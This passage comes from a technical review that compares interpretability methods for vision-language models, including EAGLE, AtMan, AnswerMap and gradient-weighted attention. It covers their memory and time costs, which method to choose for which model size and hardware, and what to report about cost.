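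Changing the wording affected the overlap in much the same way for images with fewer than 10 objects as for images with more than 30, although the models made far larger errors on the crowded images. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that a model can attend to the objects and still fail to count them.

The small images kept memory use low. Qwen2.5-VL turns a 512×512 image into about 324 image tokens, so with the question, the sequence has roughly 400 positions. In a decoder with 64 layers of 40 heads, a typical shape for 32 billion parameters, the 16-bit and 32-bit copies of the attention maps together take 2.5 GB and the attention gradients take 0.8 GB, compared with 64 GB for the weights. A 1920×1080 screenshot would have 2,691 image tokens, and the two copies would take 116 GB.

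Sengupta and colleagues don't name their GPUs or attention implementation. They cite speed and stability as reasons for multiplying only the last K layers' maps.

They also changed the attention weights directly in the late layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, doubling attention to the objects and halving attention to the background. On textured backgrounds, this lowered the mean relative counting error from 0.08 to 0.07 and raised accuracy from 33% to 35%. Making every layer attend only to image tokens reduced accuracy to zero. A strong change to attention can break the model, and its output is then weak evidence about the original answer. Forward-only methods that change attention carry the same risk.

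### EAGLE: low memory but thousands of passes

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, introduced EAGLE, which uses no backward pass. EAGLE ranks the regions of an image by a greedy search:

1. It divides the image into 64 regions that follow visible edges.
2. It shows the model each region alone, then the image without that region. A region scores highly if the answer is likely with only that region visible and unlikely without it.
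3. It keeps the best region, tests every remaining region in combination with it, and repeats this until it has ranked all 64.

The search tests 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 sets of regions, with two forward passes each, for a total of 4,160 passes. If a word depends on the image, its probability should change as regions are added, so the same passes also show whether it does.

Chen and colleagues tested EAGLE on the words for objects in image captions. The last column shows how often the highest point of the heatmap fell inside the object's bounding box.

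| Model | Method | Memory | Time | Insertion score | Inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-CAM | 36.7 GB | 17 s | 0.41 | 25% |
| | IGOS++ | 93.1 GB | 34 s | 0.41 | 66% |
| | Token Activation Map | 16.6 GB | 1.7 s | 0.39 | 18% |
| | EAGLE | 16.3 GB | 283 s | 0.64 | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-CAM | 44.3 GB | 25 s | 0.42 | 22% |
| | IGOS++ | 82.1 GB | 53 s | 0.48 | 67% |
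| | Token Activation Map | 18.8 GB | 4.9 s | 0.58 | 54% |
| | EAGLE | 18.0 GB | 436 s | 0.81 | 78% |

The insertion score favours search methods such as EAGLE, as it did in Gu and colleagues' comparison. The bounding boxes are a more independent test, and EAGLE also scored highest on it. However, a box marks where the object is, and the model may have used something else, such as the road around a car.

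The memory comparison depends on how the gradient methods were set up. LLaVA-CAM's 36.7 GB is close to the 37.1 GB that Gu and colleagues measured before applying memory-saving techniques. Afterwards, they measured 16.3 GB, the same as EAGLE.

EAGLE can also run faster with fewer regions. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reducing the number of regions from 64 to 36 cut the number of tests by 68% and lowered the insertion score for whole captions only from 0.70 to 0.69.

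### Model sizes and reasons of cost

Several other methods read attention or hidden states without a backward pass. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (2025) uses the hidden states at the image tokens to make a map for each generated word, and reduces interference from other words. According to Chen and colleagues, LVLM-Interpret, a 2024 tool, displays LLaVA's raw attention to the image.

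Two papers use attention to improve a model's answers. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) highlights the parts of the image that the model attends to, then asks the question again. *Pay More Attention To Text In High-Resolution MLLMs* (2026) uses attention maps to select regions that contain evidence.

*AnswerMap* (2026) needs only the model's output probabilities. It asks the model about strips of the image and combines the answers into a map.

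| Work | Method | Largest model | Input | Hardware | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sengupta and colleagues | Gradient-weighted attention, Grad-CAM | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 512×512 pixels | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues | EAGLE | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64 regions | – | Any |
| *Token Activation Map* | Hidden states | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in Chen and colleagues' tests | – | – | – |
| LVLM-Interpret | Raw attention | LLaVA | – | – | Must return maps |
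| *Seeing but Not Believing* | Attention maps | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | – | 80 GB A100 | Eager |
| *Pay More Attention To Text* | Attention maps | Qwen2.5-VL | Up to 16,384 image tokens | A800 | FlashAttention-2 |
| *AnswerMap* | Questions about strips | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, and GPT-6-sol by API | 512 pixels on the long side | – | Any |
| Kang and colleagues | Trained estimator (VSTREAM) | GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 16–128 regions | – | Must return weights |
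| Yuan and colleagues | Contribution matrix (VTRACE) | Qwen3-VL-8B | About 3,000 tokens | 96 GB RTX PRO 6000 | – |
| Gu and colleagues | Search over masks (TRACE) | LLaVA-1.5-7B, in the memory test | 64 regions | 32 GB RTX 5090 | FlashAttention-2 where available |

Eight of these works have a clear parameter count. The largest model has 7 billion parameters in four of them, 8 or 9 billion in two, and about 30 billion in two. This sample is small and may not represent the field. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it needs the memory of a 30B model but much less computation.

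Four of the works state a reason of cost for their choice of method or model:

| Problem | What the researchers did instead |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 ran out of memory on an 80 GB GPU with eager attention | *Seeing but Not Believing* took the attention maps from Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| ViCrop, an earlier cropping method, didn't fit in 80 GB | *Pay More Attention To Text* used a rewritten version that peaked at 21 GB |
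| Masking methods such as RISE need 4,000–8,000 passes per map | *AnswerMap* used 16 queries |
| Backward passes and masking are too slow to follow a model's reasoning live | Kang and colleagues trained an estimator |

*Seeing but Not Believing* works around the memory failure by using maps from Qwen2.5-VL for LLaVA-NeXT. This is reasonable for improving answers, but those maps can't explain why LLaVA-NeXT gave its answer. The failure is also surprising, because a 7B model of LLaVA's shape with 2,880 image tokens needs only about 31 GB for its weights and 16-bit maps. The paper attributes the failure to a memory leak, but leaving gradient recording on could also explain it, since that would bring the run close to 80 GB.

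Memory may be one reason so many studies stop near 7 billion parameters, but this evidence doesn't prove it. Researchers also choose models of this size because earlier papers report results for them. Evaluation adds computation too. A deletion test that removes 64 regions one by one takes 64 more forward passes for every heatmap, far more computation than a single gradient attribution.

Work on gradient-weighted attention has continued with *GLIMPSE* (2025), which weights heads and layers by their importance and combines the maps for all the generated tokens into one. Like the original rule, it needs the attention maps and their gradients.

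### AtMan and the argument that gradients don't scale

Deiseroth and colleagues argued in 2023 that gradient methods need too much memory for large models. Their alternative, AtMan, weakens attention to one input token at a time and measures how much less likely the answer becomes.

To measure a token's relevance, AtMan multiplies the token's column of attention scores by 1 − f before the softmax, in every head and layer. Deiseroth and colleagues set f to 0.9, which reduces the scores to a tenth of their size. The token's relevance is the resulting increase in the answer's cross-entropy, or negative log-probability. For the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and" with the target "fries", suppressing "burgers" raises the cross-entropy from 1.72 to 14.2, more than suppressing any other word does.

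Suppressing a single token works less well for images, because neighbouring tokens often show the same object. AtMan therefore also suppresses every token whose vector has a cosine similarity s of at least 0.7 with the chosen token's. It multiplies each such token's scores by 1 − 0.9s, so a similarity of 0.8 reduces them to 28% of their original values.

Deiseroth and colleagues tested AtMan on MAGMA, a vision-language model with versions of 6, 13 and 30 billion parameters. They used 27,871 photographs with outlined objects, asked the model to complete "This is a picture of", and measured the share of the heatmap that fell on the labelled object.

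| MAGMA-6B | Precision |
|---|---|
| AtMan | 65.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 60.5 |
| Input×gradient | 59.1 |
| Chefer and colleagues' earlier method | 58.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 55.2 |
| Attention rollout | 43.6 |

The labelled objects covered 56% of the image on average, so a uniform heatmap would score about 56. AtMan scored 9.5 points above that, and Chefer and colleagues' method only about 2. AtMan's precision fell slightly in the larger models, to 64.8 at 13 billion parameters and 63.6 at 30 billion.

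Deiseroth and colleagues measured memory use on an 80 GB A100 with sequences of 128 to 1,024 tokens. AtMan needed about as much memory as an ordinary forward pass. Chefer and colleagues' method needed more than twice as much and exceeded 80 GB on larger models or longer inputs.

In a separate test, AtMan took 1–3 seconds to explain an image of 144 tokens in a prompt of about 165 tokens. This was roughly ten times as long as the gradient method took, even though AtMan processed 16 inputs at once. The gradient method failed on a model with 34 billion parameters when total memory was limited to 80 GB.

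### Does the argument still hold?

At 16 bits, 34 billion weights take 68 GB, leaving only 12 GB for everything else. Parameter gradients would take another 68 GB, but attribution doesn't need them. In one test, Deiseroth and colleagues turned off gradients for everything except "the attention tensors" and reached the same conclusion. If those tensors included the attention layers' weights, about a third of the parameter gradients would still have been in memory.

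The failed run should fit if all the weights are frozen. Suppose the decoder has 48 layers, 56 heads per layer and a hidden size of 7,168, which are common dimensions for a model of about this size. At 165 positions, both copies of the attention maps take less than 0.5 GB in total, and the other stored activations take about 1 GB. Including the weights, the run needs roughly 70 GB.

At 1,024 positions, a standard run with eager attention would need about 91 GB, so the original objection to gradient methods holds. Gradient checkpointing and accumulation from the top layer down would reduce this to about 70 GB. Deiseroth and colleagues were therefore right about the implementations they tested, but the memory limit doesn't apply to gradient methods in general. Gradients still become impractical when the weights alone nearly fill the GPU.

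AtMan's disadvantage in time has grown, because current models use more image tokens. These are estimates for a decoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B's shape at 100 trillion operations per second:

| Image tokens | Total positions | AtMan, one token at a time | One forward and backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 640 | 51 s | 0.2 s |
| 2,040 | 2,100 | 10 min | 0.6 s |

Suppressing whole regions reduces the number of operations, whereas processing several inputs at once only makes better use of the GPU. With 64 regions, the longer input would take about 20 seconds.

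### Running AtMan with a fused kernel

AtMan's change to the attention scores might seem to require eager attention. But the score between query i and key j is

Sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d,

and multiplying it by a constant c gives

cSᵢⱼ = qᵢ·(ckⱼ)/√d.

Multiplying key vector j by c also multiplies column j of the attention scores by c. The researcher can therefore scale the key in every layer and call FlashAttention as usual, leaving the queries and values unchanged. To suppress similar tokens too, the researcher gives each key its own factor.

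This also works in models where several query heads share a key, because AtMan uses the same factor in every head. The code can scale the keys before or after rotating them to encode position, because the result is the same. Positions before the first suppressed token don't change, so the code can reuse their key-value cache across runs.

In any attention implementation, AtMan's multiplication wrongly strengthens attention when the score is negative. Scores of 2, 1 and −1 give attention weights of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Multiplying the first score by 0.1 lowers its weight to 0.28, as intended, but multiplying the third by 0.1 raises its weight to 0.08.

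Adding a negative number to the score, as an SDPA mask can, avoids this. Deiseroth and colleagues tried this and found that it performed slightly better than multiplication when AtMan suppressed one token at a time, but slightly worse when it also suppressed similar tokens.

### Models behind an inference server

Large assistants usually run on inference servers that process requests from many users together. These servers fill most of the GPU memory with weights and key-value caches, switch off gradient recording, and often use attention kernels that have no backward pass. The user receives text and sometimes log-probabilities. Adding attribution would require storing activations for the chosen request and replacing some of the kernels. Deiseroth and colleagues describe two alternatives, either leaving about half the GPU memory free or deploying a separate copy of the model for explanations.

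A separate copy of a 70B model takes 140 GB at 16 bits. Suppose the decoder has 80 layers and a hidden size of 8,192, and the input is a screenshot with 2,040 image tokens and 60 text tokens. With a fused kernel and checkpointing, attribution needs about 143 GB, which fits on two 80 GB GPUs. Without checkpointing, it needs 183 GB and a third GPU. One attribution takes about 9 seconds if the two GPUs work one after the other.

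The copy should use the same weights and precision as the server. A 4-bit copy could fit on one 80 GB GPU, but it is suitable only if the server also uses those 4-bit weights. The researcher also needs the exact token IDs, the processed image and any hidden system prompt.

If running a second copy isn't worthwhile, the researcher can send the server modified images. Masking 64 regions one at a time takes 65 requests, including one for the original image. The server has to return the log-probability of the original answer for every request. Many services return log-probabilities only for the tokens the model generates, which limits this method to short answers such as "yes" or "red".

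*AnswerMap* reduces the number of requests. It cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips, shows the model each strip alone and asks whether it contains the thing in question. The value of each cell in the 8×8 map is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability for its column.

The paper tests the maps with an agreement score and a deletion test. The agreement score is the probability that a map scores the cell the model points to higher than a random cell, so 0.5 is chance. The deletion test covers up the 8 highest-scoring of the 64 cells and counts how many correct answers change.

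| Qwen3-VL-4B | Agreement | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| *AnswerMap*, 16 queries | 0.82 | 53% |
| Masking one cell at a time, 65 passes | 0.65 | 49% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.66 | 37% |
| Token Activation Map | 0.69 | 33% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.38 | 19% |
| Random cells | 0.49 | 8% |

On Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, *AnswerMap* and masking changed almost the same share of answers, 45.8% and 45.0%. The main advantage of *AnswerMap* there is speed. Each map took 0.4 to 1.3 seconds on models from 4B to 30B, four to five times faster than masking.

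The comparison with gradient-weighted attention is less certain. The paper describes its baselines as "answer-free", so the gradients may not have been computed from the answer that the deletion test measured.

*AnswerMap* also differs from most attribution methods because it finds where the model recognises something, which may not be what led to the original answer. It works poorly for relations such as "left of", since a strip may show only one of the objects. If two objects are in different rows and columns, the map also marks the two empty cells where one object's row crosses the other's column.

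### Choosing a method

1. **Check access.** Without the weights, use *AnswerMap* to locate an object or mask regions to explain an answer. If the service returns no log-probabilities, record whether the answer changes.
2. **Count the positions in the prepared input.** Estimate memory for a fused kernel first, and leave several gigabytes free.
3. **Start with AttnLRP if the weights are available and the model is supported.** If the run doesn't fit, turn on checkpointing, then add a second GPU.
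4. **Use gradient-weighted attention only if the aim is to study attention.** Eager attention is fine for short inputs. For longer ones, accumulate relevance from the top layer down.
5. **Decide how many maps each answer needs.** One backward pass is enough for a summed map. If every token needs its own map, masking 64 regions is usually cheaper. VTRACE is also worth considering if its attention maps fit in memory.
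6. **Test the chosen method on a sample by masking.**

**A 7B model, 640 positions and a 24 GB GPU.** Every method in the table fits, so time decides. EAGLE's time is Chen and colleagues' measurement for captions, and the others are estimates:

| Method | Peak memory | Time per answer | Time for 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, fused kernel | 17 GB | 0.2 s | 3 min |
| Gradient-weighted attention, eager | 19 GB | 0.2 s | 3 min |
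| Masking 64 regions | 15 GB | 6 s | 1.6 h |
| EAGLE | 16 GB | 258 s | 3 days |

AttnLRP is the best first choice here. EAGLE makes sense for a few important answers, where several minutes each is acceptable.

**With a 7B model, 4,096 positions and an 80 GB GPU**, gradient-weighted attention runs out of memory under eager attention, which needs 131 GB. AttnLRP with a fused kernel needs 29 GB and about 1.4 seconds, so it is again the first choice unless the researcher has the custom code for accumulating relevance from the top layer down. Masking 64 regions takes about 42 seconds, and an EAGLE search would take about 45 minutes at the same rate. Everything except the eager run fits in memory, so there is no reason to shrink the image or quantise the weights.

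For a 70B model behind an inference server, the choice depends on how many answers need explaining each day. Masking 64 regions of the screenshot above takes about 200 seconds of GPU time per answer. Keeping a second copy of the model loaded occupies two GPUs all day, or 172,800 GPU-seconds, which is as much as masking uses for about 870 answers. Below that number, masking through the existing server uses less GPU time.

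Above that threshold, a permanent second copy is cheaper and can explain about 9,000 answers a day. A team that doesn't need explanations immediately can lower the cost further by saving the requests and loading the second copy once a day to process them in a batch. *AnswerMap* would take only about 7 GPU-seconds per screenshot because its strips cover the image just twice, so it is a good method to try first for locating an object.

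### What to report about cost

Memory figures should be reported with their settings, because memory use can vary widely with the model and task. In Chen and colleagues' results, IGOS++ on Qwen2.5-VL-3B used 71.6 GB for captions but 19.8 GB for visual questions. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it used 48.2 GB for captions and 92.9 GB for questions. LLaVA-1.5 uses a fixed number of image tokens, so image size can't explain the difference between tasks on that model.

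A report on an attribution run should therefore state:

- the exact model, its numerical precision and any quantisation
- the number of image tokens and total positions, including the longest input
- the method's variant, the layers it covers and the token or sum of tokens it explains
- the attention implementation, and the precision of the softmax if it is eager
- whether the weights were frozen, and any checkpointing or offloading
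- the GPU, the batch size and the software versions
- peak memory, in decimal or binary gigabytes
- time per answer, and whether it includes generation or evaluation
- the number of forward and backward passes

Researchers who leave out a method because it needs too much memory or compute should report whether they ran it and it failed or only estimated that it would. They should also report which memory-saving measures they tried.

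### Checking whether a cheap map is good enough

A cheap map doesn't have to match an expensive one everywhere. It has to identify the regions that affect the answer. A small test before the main run can check this:

1. Choose about 100 inputs that resemble the real task, including some that the model answers incorrectly.
2. Compute the cheap map for each answer and mask the highest-scoring 10% of the image.
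3. Mask a random area of the same size and compare how far the answer's log-probability falls in each case.
4. Repeat the test with blurring instead of grey patches, because the model may react to the patches themselves.
5. On 20 of the inputs, mask 64 regions one at a time and compare their ranking with the cheap map's.

For a 7B model at 640 positions, the first four steps take about 500 forward passes, or 45 seconds. The last step takes about two minutes.

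The researcher should decide in advance how large a difference from random masking is enough. If the test counts changed answers, 100 inputs give a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points, so a difference of 25% against 20% would not be convincing. *AnswerMap* reports a convincing difference of 53% against 8% on 400 questions.

If the map from the lower-compute method fails only on certain inputs, such as crowded images or incorrect answers, the researcher can use masking for those and the lower-compute method for the rest. If the map does no better than random masking overall, the savings in compute and memory don't justify using it.
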